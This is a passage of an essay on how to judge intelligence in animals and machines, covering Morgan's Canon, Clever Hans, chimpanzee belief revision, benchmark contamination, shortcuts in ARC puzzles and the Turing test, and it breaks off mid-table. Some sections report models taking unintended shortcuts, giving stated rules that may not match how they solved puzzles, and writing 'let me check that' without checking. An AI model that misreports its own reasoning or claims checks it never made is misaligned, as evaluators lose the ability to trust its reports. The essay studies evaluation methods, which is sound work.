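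Explanations can also be simple in different ways. Suppose a chimpanzee behaves sensibly in twenty situations where it matters what a rival can see. One ability, knowing what others see, could explain this, and so could twenty learned rules. The single ability is a higher process in Morgan's sense, but the explanation is much shorter.

In 2008 Simon Fitzpatrick proposed replacing the Canon with evidentialism, under which researchers accept whichever explanation the evidence favours, whether it involves higher or lower mental processes, and admit that they do not know when the evidence favours neither. The Canon could be defended as a way to correct people's tendency to see human-like minds in animals too readily, but a general bias is a poor guide to any particular animal, and a rule strong enough to correct it may create the opposite bias. Because the associative explanation is often easier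 to state precisely, researchers can still test it first without believing it in the meantime.

The primatologist Frans de Waal used parsimony to argue against Morgan's Canon. He reasoned that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, similar mental processes probably produce the behaviour, since otherwise the same behaviour would have had to evolve in two different ways. He called the refusal to consider shared processes "anthropodenial".

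Sober has compared this argument with how biologists reconstruct evolutionary history, where they look for the account that needs the fewest changes. The number of changes depends on what the common ancestor could do. Suppose humans solve some problem by reasoning, and chimpanzees solve it too, but nobody knows how. If the ancestor could not solve it, one change is enough if both species reason, but two are needed if humans reason and chimpanzees use association.

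But if the ancestor already solved the problem by association, reasoning could have evolved once before the lineages split, or once afterwards in humans alone. Each history needs one change, so counting changes gives no reason to prefer either. If gorillas and orangutans turned out to solve the problem by reasoning, an early origin would again need the fewest changes.

De Waal's argument is therefore good when researchers know enough about a species' close relatives.

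### Choosing the null hypothesis

A preference for lower processes also affects how researchers use statistics. A null hypothesis is an assumption that they keep unless their results would be very improbable if it were true. The conventional threshold is a probability below 0.05. In studies of animal minds, the null hypothesis is usually that the animals are guessing or relying on a simple process. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich argued in 2015 that this practice makes researchers underestimate animals. She proposed that they use the best-supported hypothesis as the null instead of the simplest one.

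In a hypothetical experiment, eight crows each choose once between two tools. If they rely on association, they have to guess and are right half the time, whereas if they understand the tools, they are right 80 per cent of the time.

If association is the null hypothesis, the researcher can reject it only when at least seven crows choose correctly. Crows that are guessing would do this about 3.5 per cent of the time, and crows that understand the tools about half the time. She is therefore unlikely to credit guessing crows with understanding, but she has about an even chance of missing real understanding.

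If her null hypothesis is that the crows understand, she can reject it only if three or fewer are right. If four, five or six are right, she cannot reject either hypothesis, so she keeps whichever one she started with.

| Crows that choose correctly | If association is the null | If understanding is the null | How many times likelier with understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | Keep association | Keep understanding | 0.17 |
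| 5 of 8 | Keep association | Keep understanding | 0.67 |
| 6 of 8 | Keep association | Keep understanding | 2.7 |
| 7 of 8 | Reject association | Keep understanding | 10.7 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which does not require a default explanation. Six correct choices are modest evidence for understanding and four are fairly good evidence against it, but a researcher following the usual practice would keep association as the explanation in both cases. But calculating the ratio requires an estimate of how often crows with understanding would succeed. The figure of 80 per cent was invented, and nobody knows the figure for real crows.

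Mikhalevich's proposal has a similar difficulty, because the two sides often disagree about which hypothesis has the best evidence. For a species that nobody has studied much, the best-supported hypothesis may still be associative learning, since researchers have found it in so many kinds of animal.

In 2012 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes used evidence of this sort to give a qualified defence of associative explanations. She rejected the Canon because she found no adequate justification for it, but she pointed out that associative learning is widespread among animals and contributes to complex human behaviour, including imitation. She called the failure to consider it "association-blindness" and the assumption that it beats any rival "simple-mindedness". Heyes wanted researchers to test associative hypotheses against the alternatives, which seems the best use of such hypotheses. An associative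 explanation is much more convincing when it uses an animal's recorded experience to predict what the animal will do next.

### Halina's case against the Standard View

Heyes still treats association as one explanation among others. Halina questions what she calls the "Standard View", which divides intelligent animals from animals that rely on instinct and association. On this view, intelligent animals adapt to new situations by imagining, planning and reasoning about causes, while other animals cope only with the circumstances that evolution or training has prepared them for.

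Dennett named the supposed types. Darwinian creatures have inherited behaviour that they cannot change. Skinnerian creatures learn by trying actions and repeating the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test actions in an inner model of the world, so they can reject a bad one without suffering its consequences. They also have the abilities of the other two types. Dennett suspected that if purely Skinnerian creatures existed, they would be simple invertebrates.

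Halina argues that no animal is purely Darwinian or Skinnerian in the way people usually imagine these types. Inherited tendencies often guide learning without fixing its result. For example, a newly hatched chick is inclined to approach things that move like animals and have face-like features, but it has to learn what its mother looks like. A much more specific tendency might make the chick reject its own mother because of her colour, while a much less specific one might lead it to follow something that cannot look after it.

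The same is true of behaviour that once seemed entirely inherited, such as nest building in birds. Alexis Breen and colleagues reviewed almost 150 years of research and concluded that nest building involves several kinds of learning, including learning from other birds. Humans probably have inherited tendencies as well. Three-month-old babies, who cannot yet reach for things, look longer when someone takes an unnecessarily roundabout path to a ball that lights up when touched, but not when the ball lights up without contact. We would not call people unintelligent because they started life with such tendencies.

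Halina's criticism of how people talk about association draws on the philosopher Mike Dacey and the psychologist Daniel Hanus. Dacey argues that people mistake the abstractness of associative models for simplicity. A railway map is simple because it leaves out the signals, engines and drivers that make a real railway complicated. Similarly, a model may include a learned link between a sound and food but leave out the process that links them, which could be complicated and could differ between species.

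Hanus points out that associative models have become so varied that one of them could simulate almost any result. If so, we learn very little from the claim that association could explain a result. A researcher can rule out a particular associative model combined with a particular history of learning, but not association in general, because someone can always propose a richer model.

These arguments against treating association as the opposite of intelligence are convincing. Halina cites a study by Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues (2009) in which people who were better at associative learning also tended to have higher general intelligence. The link remained after the researchers controlled for working memory and processing speed. People's intelligence seems to depend partly on association.

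These arguments are less convincing as a reason to stop excluding explanations. Once we know that a flashing light prompted the chicken, we know that it could not do the same task with pencil and paper. One of Halina's own examples supports excluding specific alternatives. Someone who sees a striped animal at the zoo has good reason to believe it is a zebra rather than a horse or a rhinoceros, but she has not ruled out a perfect simulation of a zebra. Evidence always favours a belief over certain alternatives, so researchers need to say which ones they mean.

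### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg, Eva Jablonka and their colleagues have described a form of association that is far from the usual picture of a rigid habit. They call it unlimited associative learning. An animal capable of it can

- learn about new stimuli, and about combinations of stimuli from several senses;
- learn new combinations of actions;
- connect events even when there is a gap in time between them;
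- build new associations on old ones, which psychologists call second-order conditioning.

"Unlimited" means that the range of things an animal can learn is too large to list. Suppose an animal can recognise ten colours, ten smells and ten sounds. If it can only learn about them separately, it has 30 possible signals for food. If it can also learn about combinations of a colour, a smell and a sound, it has another thousand. It could learn that a blue flower with a certain smell contains nectar only when there is no buzzing nearby, even though the colour and smell alone do not predict nectar.

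Second-order conditioning allows associative learning to explain still more behaviour. If a dog has learned that a bell means food, and a light then regularly comes before the bell, the dog can learn to respond to the light even though food has never directly followed it. Long chains of such associations can produce behaviour that looks planned, as in Lind's simulation.

Ginsburg and Jablonka surveyed research on learning and found these abilities in almost all vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees and cockroaches) and some cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid). They and their colleagues think such a system makes flexible, goal-directed behaviour possible. If they are right, an animal could show all four of Coelho Mollo's symptoms by association alone.

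Halina argues that anyone who thinks unlimited associative learning is too complicated to count as association would first have to explain what unites ordinary associative models, and that nobody has done this well. The label matters less than it may seem, because an animal that can learn about combinations and build on what it already knows will behave differently from one that cannot, and researchers can test for the difference.

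### Comparing animals with an inflated picture of humans

Morgan thought that people needed accurate knowledge of their own minds before they could judge the minds of animals. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that people often lack such knowledge. He coined the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring animals against an inflated picture of human thought. The word combines anthropocentrism with confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false account of why one did something. People tend to attribute their actions to rational choice when the situation produced them. If psychologists take such accounts as the standard, an animal has to reason better than most people do to count as reasoning at all.

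In the trap-tube task, food lies inside a transparent tube with a trap in its floor, and an animal has to push or pull the food out without letting it fall into the trap. Chimpanzees, rooks and New Caledonian crows have all attempted it. An animal might succeed because it understands that unsupported objects fall, or because it has learned a rule such as "move the food away from the trap".

A common control is to turn the tube over, so that the trap is on top and cannot catch anything. An animal that still avoids the trap appears to be following the rule. But in 2006, Silva and Silva gave adult humans the trap-tube task, and Halina reports that the adults' performance also fitted a simple rule better than abstract causal principles. The adults presumably knew that things fall, but may not have used that knowledge because a rule is quicker and usually good enough.

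Following a rule in this task is therefore weak evidence that an animal lacks causal understanding, since creatures with that understanding follow it too. In a better test, following the rule would mean losing the food. An experimenter could arrange the tube so that the food can only come out past the harmless trap, and give people the same version.

The human results do not show that crows understand the tube as well as people do. Adults who follow a rule with the tube can usually explain why food falls into a hole, and can use that knowledge elsewhere. Buckner argues that it is unfair to deny crows an ability because of a test that would also lead researchers to deny it to people who plainly have it.

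### "Intelligence" as an umbrella term

Halina concludes that "intelligence" is an umbrella term that directs researchers towards a broad class of behaviour worth studying, but is too vague for detailed scientific work. One of her reasons is that no single process seems to underlie everything people call intelligent. Another is that more of an ability is not always better. For example, a woman researchers call AJ remembers what she did on each day over decades and finds it exhausting. Children do better than adults on problems with unfamiliar solutions because they are more willing to adopt unfamiliar explanations, but adults run less risk by relying on explanations that have worked before.

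Such trade-offs make it hard to rank species on one scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the same assumption of a single scale in discussions of AI and calls it the linear model. Halina would instead ask how a particular animal achieves a particular goal in its own surroundings, and how its method resembles or differs from those of others.

Coelho Mollo agrees with much of this. He also leaves the underlying processes open and doubts that a strict definition exists. But he thinks a shared notion of intelligence adds something to scientific explanations, whereas Halina expects explanations to come from research on specific abilities, such as memory and learning.

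Coelho Mollo's concept would be more useful for prediction if the symptoms usually occurred together, but the evidence so far is mixed. In great-tailed grackles, a North American bird, Corina Logan found no correlation between behavioural flexibility and either success or speed in solving problems. Other studies of humans and animals have not found the expected link between flexibility and the ability to hold back a learned response. These results make it risky to infer one symptom from another, but they do not refute him, since he never claimed that intelligence is a natural kind.

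Halina seems right about explanation. "The crow got the meat because it is intelligent" explains less than "the crow watched what each pull did to the meat". But Coelho Mollo's list is more useful than a vague word when researchers are still choosing which systems to study.

The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, are more sceptical than either. They regard intelligence as a label for a mixture of traits that helped human ancestors survive, and think people apply it when a solution surprises them. California ground squirrels look clever when they chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on themselves to disguise their scent, but stupid when they freeze in front of a car, although freezing also protects them from their natural predators.

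What animals can do does not depend on whether it surprises people, though surprise may well explain when people use the word. *Portia* spiders can plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it while the prey is out of sight. Desmond and Haslam themselves point out that the spiders were doing this before anyone was surprised by it.

### Belief revision in chimpanzees

A 2025 study in *Science* shows how researchers can test specific alternative explanations without first deciding what counts as association. Jan Engelmann, Hanna Schleihauf and their colleagues tested whether chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda change their minds in response to good evidence. All five experiments involved food hidden in boxes, according to Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*.

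In the first two experiments, a chimpanzee got a clue about one box, made a choice, then got a clue about the other box and could choose again. Seeing the food through a window was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle was a weak one. The chimpanzees switched far more often when the strong clue came second. This shows that they did not always follow the latest clue or always keep their first choice, but they could have done equally well by attending only to the strongest clue.

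The third experiment used three boxes, with a strong clue for one, a weak clue for another and none for the last. The researchers removed the box with the strong clue before the chimpanzee could choose. The chimpanzees consistently took the box with the weak clue, so they must have registered it as well.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers either rattled the box with the weak clue a second time or let the chimpanzee hear another piece of food drop into it. The chimpanzees were more likely to switch to that box after the new sound than after the repeated one, so they were not simply counting clues, though they may have paid less attention to a sound they had just heard.

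The last experiment undermined a clue after the chimpanzee had relied on it. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a talk about this research, describes two versions. In one, a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone or a leaf. Of the two, only the stone could have made the noise. In the other, the chimpanzee had seen food through blurry glass, and the experimenter revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a clear screen. The 22 chimpanzees switched their choice significantly more often after the stone and the picture than after the leaf and the clear screen.

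| Simpler way of choosing | What it predicts | What the chimpanzees did |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with the first choice | Little switching in either order | Switched more when the strong clue came second |
| Follow the latest clue | Equal switching in both orders | Switched more when the strong clue came second |
| Notice only the strongest clue | A guess once that box is gone | Took the box with the weak clue |
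| Count the clues | A repeated rattle works as well as a new sound | Switched more after the new sound |
| Give each kind of clue a fixed value | A rattle counts as much after a stone as after a leaf | Switched more after the stone |

Comparing the stone with the leaf is more informative than counting switches. Suppose a rattle is nine times as likely from a box with food as from one without. Once the chimpanzee knows that the box contains a stone, the rattle is about equally likely whether or not there is food inside, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1. If nothing else favours either box, even a perfectly rational chimpanzee would have no reason to prefer the other box.

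The chimpanzees usually chose rationally, but not always. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* reports that they "almost always" chose as a rational model predicted. Nautilus' *Chimps can change their minds* gives a lower figure, with rational choices two or three times as common as others, or about 67 to 75 per cent of the total. That is enough to distinguish between the explanations in the table, but a simpler rule could still explain some chimpanzees' behaviour or some of the choices.

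Another possibility is that apes consider only one piece of evidence at a time and forget the earlier one. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports an experiment in which apes looked for more information when old and new evidence conflicted and were equally strong. They first checked where they had originally believed the food to be. An ape considering only the new evidence would have had no reason to start there.

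The talk abstract also describes a test in which a competitor chose the opposite box. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had seen evidence than when only the chimpanzee had. The result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.043), so it needs repeating more than the other results do.

Engelmann thinks the behaviour is very hard to explain unless the chimpanzees reflect on their evidence. The experiments more firmly support the weaker claim that the chimpanzees keep track of why they favoured a box. A simple program could store the rattle as its reason for choosing a box, and lower its confidence in that box when it detects a stone, without representing its own beliefs.

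Even the weaker claim is not the only explanation, because a chimpanzee might treat a stone as a bad sign whatever it had heard or seen before. An experimenter could test this by swapping the objects, so that the stone follows the sight of food and the picture of an apple follows the rattle. Neither object would explain away the evidence it now follows, so a chimpanzee that keeps track of its reasons should stay with its first choice in both cases. One that merely dislikes stones should abandon the food it has seen.

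## Hidden cues and shortcuts

Even a careful list of rival explanations can leave out unintended cues to the answer. An experimenter who knows which box holds the food may glance at it, and an animal that follows her eyes will choose correctly without weighing any evidence. Similarly, a program may do well because its training text contained the test, or because the right option in a set of puzzles is always the largest.

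### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed his horse Hans to visitors in a Berlin courtyard. After four years of lessons, Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot, moving his head or walking to an object. Asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He could apparently also read, tell the time and say which note spoiled a chord. Pfungst (1911) reports in *Clever Hans* that experienced educators placed him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

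Ordinary trickery was hard to believe. Von Osten charged no admission, and thousands of spectators noticed no signal. The zoologist and explorer Carl Georg Schillings was sceptical at first, but found that Hans answered him even when von Osten was away.

On 11 and 12 September 1904, thirteen men met to investigate Hans. They included the psychologist Carl Stumpf, the circus manager Paul Busch and the director of the Berlin zoo. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands while Hans performed. The group asked only whether anyone was cheating. It reported finding no tricks, ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar", and recommended further research. Many people nevertheless took the report to mean that Hans could think, and retellings still often say that the inquiry found his abilities genuine.

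Stumpf began that research in October with Oskar Pfungst and another colleague. They worked in a tent in the courtyard, and their main control was a questioner who did not know the answer. In one test, Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals that no person present could see. In another, von Osten whispered one number to Hans and Pfungst whispered a second, so only Hans could know the sum. They alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer, so tiredness or a bad mood would have affected both kinds about equally.

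| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

A horse that could read should have done about equally well in both columns. Hans evidently needed something from the questioner, so Pfungst used large blinders to test whether it was something he saw. Hans answered correctly in 89 per cent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and 6 per cent of the 35 in which he could not.

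The size of the blinders mattered, because Hans strained to see round them. With a smaller pair, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans answered 72 per cent of those 39 correctly. Anyone who assumed that Hans could not see in these uncertain trials would have put his success rate without sight at about 53 per cent. Several observers had made this kind of mistake and concluded that he did not need visual signs.

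Pfungst then watched the questioners and found that their movements cued Hans. After asking a question, a person leaned forward slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, the person's head jerked up very slightly, and he stopped. Timing with two stopwatches confirmed that the jerk generally came before Hans stopped, and Pfungst estimated that Hans reacted to it in about 0.3 seconds.

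The most convincing evidence came when Pfungst made these movements on purpose. Hans tapped when Pfungst leaned forward without asking anything, and tapped 20 times when Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the twentieth tap. Leaning further made Hans tap faster, which explained why Hans had seemed to hurry through large numbers. Pfungst could also ask where Hans's head was and get him to bend towards the ground.

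In the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's place. Twenty-five people in turn thought of a number or a simple sum while he tapped with his hand and watched them. All but two made the same kind of head movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and none worked out what he was looking for. The people who questioned Hans could therefore have been honest.

Hans had learned to read movements that trained observers missed, from up to three and a half metres away. Nobody had meant to teach him this, but von Osten rewarded right answers with bread and carrots, and stopping at the head jerk produced right answers. Hans was less accurate when he had to fetch one of several coloured cloths, because he then relied on which way von Osten was facing. In 73 per cent of von Osten's 63 failed trials, Hans went to the cloth next to the right one. If he had confused the names of colours, he would have had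 no reason to prefer the neighbouring cloth.

Hans showed no trace of conceptual thought after four years of excellent teaching, and Stumpf concluded that this supported the old view that such animals have none. This does not follow, because Hans could earn every carrot by watching his teacher and so had little reason to learn arithmetic. The experiments show how Hans answered, but they are weak evidence about what a horse could learn if its teacher gave no cues.

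### Helpers and hinderers

The scene an experimenter shows can also contain a hidden cue. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* traces a long dispute over such a cue in research on whether infants prefer those who help others.

In the original study, published in 2007, infants as young as six months watched a puppet show in which a wooden circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one episode a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either shape, they nearly always chose the helper. The researchers checked whether infants simply liked upward movement and found no clear preference. They concluded that infants judge others by how they treat a third party.

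In 2012 a group led by Damian Scarf noticed that the circle bounced briefly at the top of the hill after the triangle helped it up, but did not bounce after the square pushed it down. Infants might have preferred the triangle because they liked the bouncing. The group rebuilt the show in three versions for which the two explanations make different predictions.

| When the circle bounces | Choice if infants like helping | Choice if infants like bouncing |
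|---|---|---|
| After help | Helper | Helper |
| After hindrance | Helper | Hinderer |
| After both | Helper | Either |

The infants' choices followed the bouncing, and they split evenly when the circle bounced in both episodes.

Kiley Hamlin, the first author of the original study, replied in 2015 with further experiments indicating that small differences in Scarf's scenes might have kept infants from seeing that the circle had a goal. This is a serious objection, because pushing the circle uphill helps it only if it is trying to reach the top. Scarf's scenes may have removed the evidence of helping along with the unwanted cue.

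In 2024, researchers in 37 laboratories published a much larger replication of the original study and found no significant difference between how often infants chose the helper and the hinderer. This is strong evidence against a reliable preference in that set-up, though infants might notice the difference between helping and hindering without caring which puppet they reach for. It also means there is much less for the bouncing explanation to account for. Researchers had spent years arguing about the cause of an effect that may not be reliable, whereas nobody doubted that Hans gave right answers when his questioner knew them.

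### Contamination and shortcuts in AI

AI researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If the questions were in the model's training data, which is called contamination, the model may answer correctly from memory alone. Removing exact copies only partly solves the problem, because a model can still put together an answer from similar questions and answers it has seen. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval".

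A model can also succeed on questions it has never seen by using a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the test but not in general. Voudouris and colleagues compare image-recognition networks with Clever Hans for this reason. The networks can match people at naming objects in ordinary photographs, but changes to the images too small for people to notice can make their accuracy collapse, which Voudouris and colleagues attribute to reliance on superficial features such as texture.

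A tester can check for either problem by changing something that should not matter. Language models receive the coloured grids of the ARC puzzles as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced each digit with a symbol such as "!" or "&" and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. In two runs on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77 and 81 per cent with digits, but 63 and 67 per cent with symbols.

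Beger and colleagues think that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the digits. The symbols may also have been harder to read. Models process text in chunks called tokens, each of which can cover several characters. Voudouris and colleagues describe how an awkward division into tokens makes arithmetic harder for models. GPT-5.2 still solved nearly two thirds of the puzzles with symbols, so familiarity with the digits can explain only part of its success.

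### Right grids and unintended rules

In their main experiment, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format as ARC. Each puzzle is about one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". They asked three models from 2025 for the rule as well as the grid, then judged by hand whether the rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended.

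The table shows results for the models with text input and a programming tool. The last three columns divide up the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended or wrong rule | Rule unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 27.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 7.3% | 18.8% |

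In Mitchell's summary, models stated the intended rule for about 70 per cent of their correct grids, and people for about 90 per cent. The human figure leaves out the rules that nobody could classify. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the rate among people would be 26 per cent, almost as high as o3's and higher than Claude's. More likely, people wrote carelessly, since they had no obvious reason to hide a good rule, but the gap is less certain than the two round numbers make it seem.

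The shortcuts are clearer evidence. In one puzzle, the task was to identify the shape at the bottom of a stack. Claude's rule was to choose the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This works when shapes on top hide part of the bottom one. It would fail if a hollow frame lay on top of a solid square, because the frame would have the lower density. Other rules relied on the digits that stood for colours. In a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini sorted the shapes by size and then by these digits.

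People saw pictures, so they could not have used the digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given rows of digits would take the same shortcuts. They argue that a high score on this text version does not establish that a model used the abstractions the puzzles were designed to test, and the density rule is enough to support that.

With pictures, the models' accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. Only 29.2 per cent of o3's grids were correct, but 40.0 per cent of its rules were the intended ones. It often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Its performance therefore understated its competence with pictures and overstated it in the other format.

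ConceptARC had been public since 2023, so contamination was another worry. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Eight openly available models averaged 54 per cent on the old puzzles and 31 per cent on the new ones. The drop suggests contamination, but the new puzzles may also be harder. The new counting puzzles, for instance, require coloured stripes drawn over the original grid, whereas the old ones usually required a separate bar.

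### Whether a stated rule is the rule used

A model could produce a grid in one way and then give a different account of how it did so. People do this too when they explain their own choices. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched its grid, and it did in 92 to 98 per cent of the text puzzles.

This agreement is weaker evidence when the grid is correct, because the intended rule and a shortcut can produce the same grid. A wrong grid can be more informative. In the puzzle about top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule about sizes and colour numbers led to a wrong grid, whereas the intended rule would have led to the right one. When a model makes the specific mistake that its stated rule predicts, the rule probably played some part in how the model produced the grid.

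The models' stated rules also varied between runs. When the researchers gave each model the same 48 puzzles three times, its stated rule fell into the same category every time for only 54 to 56 per cent of the puzzles. A stated rule may therefore describe how a model solved a puzzle once, but not how it consistently solves that puzzle.

A stricter test is whether the model can keep applying its rule. Mondorf and colleagues gave ten new grids for each puzzle instead of the usual few. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of all grids right and completed all ten grids for 23 per cent of the puzzles. The second figure would have been 63 per cent if the model had known the rule for 63 per cent of the puzzles and applied it perfectly, and about 1 per cent if it had had an independent 63 per cent chance of solving each grid.

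Some of those failures could be slips, because a grid with one wrong cell counts as wrong. A solver that always knew the rule but made a mistake in one grid in twenty would complete all ten correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. Three examples may also fit several rules. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network on 24 examples of each puzzle instead of three, the share of puzzles on which it completed all ten grids rose from 2 to 58 per cent. Larger commercial models might be more consistent than the models they tested.

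They also looked inside the models. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar patterns of activity. In 73 per cent of comparisons, a puzzle's pattern was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure hardly changed when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. Grouping by concept, such as "inside and outside", was weaker, at 64.5 per cent.

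Mondorf and colleagues note that they have not shown that the model uses these patterns to solve the puzzles. Researchers could test this by altering a pattern to resemble the one for moving objects, then checking whether the model starts to move objects. Pfungst ran a similar test when he jerked his head on purpose.

### The gaming problem

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews have raised a related difficulty about sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure. Researchers look for behavioural signs of sentience in animals. A crab that nurses an injured claw, for example, gives some evidence of pain, because we would not expect it to do so if it felt none. An LLM, however, has learned from text by people who do feel pain, so it can describe an ache convincingly whether or not it feels anything. A system trained on human output may therefore reproduce the signs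 of sentience without being sentient, which Birch and Andrews call the gaming problem.

The behaviour is now about as probable without the feeling as with it, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the system is trained to produce text like what people write, and people write about their feelings.

The problem carries over only partly to intelligence. A system can describe pain convincingly without feeling any, but a program that adds any two numbers correctly is adding, even if it learned to do so from sums that people had worked out. It would be particularly odd to say that a system only imitates generality in Coelho Mollo's sense, because the system would need real generality to keep up the imitation.

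The gaming problem still matters when a test covers only a small part of an ability. For example, a program with a stored list of sums can pass a test drawn from that list, but it would fail on new sums. Pain is harder to test for, because no new question would clearly distinguish a system that feels pain from one that has read enough about it. Hans failed when his questioner did not know the answer, and the closest equivalent test for an LLM is a problem whose solution nobody has ever written down.

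Some supposed signs of intelligence are also easier to reproduce than others. An LLM may write "let me check that" without checking anything, because people often write it, or say that it wants to help without having a goal. Such remarks are weak evidence by themselves, but a tester can instead put an error in the model's earlier work and see whether the model finds it. Philosophers who think, as Grzankowski does, that intelligence requires a particular inner process will see a bigger problem, because on their view even a system with unlimited success at the task could lack intelligence.

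### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell proposes six principles for testing babies, animals and machines, which she first presented at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. The abstract of her talk, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, suggests that models beat people on benchmarks yet struggle with real tasks partly because AI researchers have neglected well-founded methods from psychology.

| Principle | Error it helps to prevent | Example |
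|---|---|---|
| Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits | Taking a resemblance to people at face value | A monkey's "smile" expresses terror |
| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls | Accepting the first explanation that fits | Hans seemed to do arithmetic |
| Vary the test in new ways | Mistaking familiarity with certain questions for a general ability | GPT-5.2 did worse when symbols replaced digits |
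| Be curious about how the system does the task | Crediting a right answer to the wrong process | Claude used density to find the bottom shape |
| Separate performance from competence | Treating a score as a direct measure of the ability | o3 found more rules than it could apply to pictures |
| Analyse failures and value negative results | Keeping a belief because only successes get attention | Thirty-seven laboratories found no preference for helpers |

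The second principle is the most useful in these cases, but it depends on someone thinking of the right alternative explanation. The original infant researchers ran several controls and still missed the bouncing. Another group, which had a reason to doubt the result, noticed it. Mitchell thinks this kind of exchange is essential and too rare in AI research, where reviewers often dismiss repeated or slightly extended experiments as "incremental".

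Controls also fail to persuade people who can explain away any result. Von Osten held that Hans could tell when a questioner did not know the answer, and that the horse then lost respect for the questioner and gave silly replies on purpose. When Hans failed the first tests with blinders, von Osten was astonished and furious with him, but by the next day he believed in the horse as firmly as before. If he had written down beforehand which results would change his mind, he would have found it harder to blame the failures on the horse's mood.

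## Human-like conversation as evidence of intelligence

Unlike a benchmark, the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 has no fixed questions that a model could have met in training, because the interrogator can ask about anything. In its usual form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes it, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without knowing which is which. The person tries to help the interrogator identify them, and the machine tries to pass as the person. (The encyclopedia argues that Turing's other writings support this version over the one that Sterrett prefers.)

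Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless" to discuss, and offered the imitation game as a more precise replacement. He predicted that by about the year 2000, machines would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

### Definition, guarantee or evidence

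Turing did not claim that only good conversationalists are intelligent, and hardly anyone defends his test as a definition of intelligence, though some critics treat it as one. Under that definition, everything that passes is intelligent and everything that fails is not. Ravens would fail, and so would a machine that refused to lie, since the interrogator could ask whether it was a machine.

A more modest reading is that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. A raven that fails might then still be intelligent, but nothing could possibly pass without being intelligent. A single conceivable counterexample would refute this claim.

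The philosopher James Moor treats passing the Turing test as inductive evidence of intelligence, which later discoveries can outweigh. For example, if investigators found that a hidden person had typed the machine's replies, they would withdraw their verdict that the machine was intelligent. This reading fits Turing's wording, since he wrote about an interrogator's chances of being right. It also treats human-like conversation like any other behavioural sign of intelligence. The strength of this evidence depends on how many imitation games are played, how long they last and how skilled the players are.

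Playing many games mainly guards against luck. A program that fools one interrogator in five has a 20 per cent chance of winning a single game, but only about a 0.3 per cent chance of winning ten or more out of twenty. More games don't correct for a blind spot that interrogators share, because the program can exploit it every time.

### The San Diego experiments

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test at the University of California San Diego with 126 psychology students, then repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side and had up to five minutes to decide which was with a person. The software delayed the AI systems' replies so they would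 not arrive implausibly fast.

The systems included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. It served as a control, because interrogators who were guessing or not paying attention would have chosen it about half the time. The table shows how often interrogators chose each system over the real person in 1,023 games.

| System | Persona prompt | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
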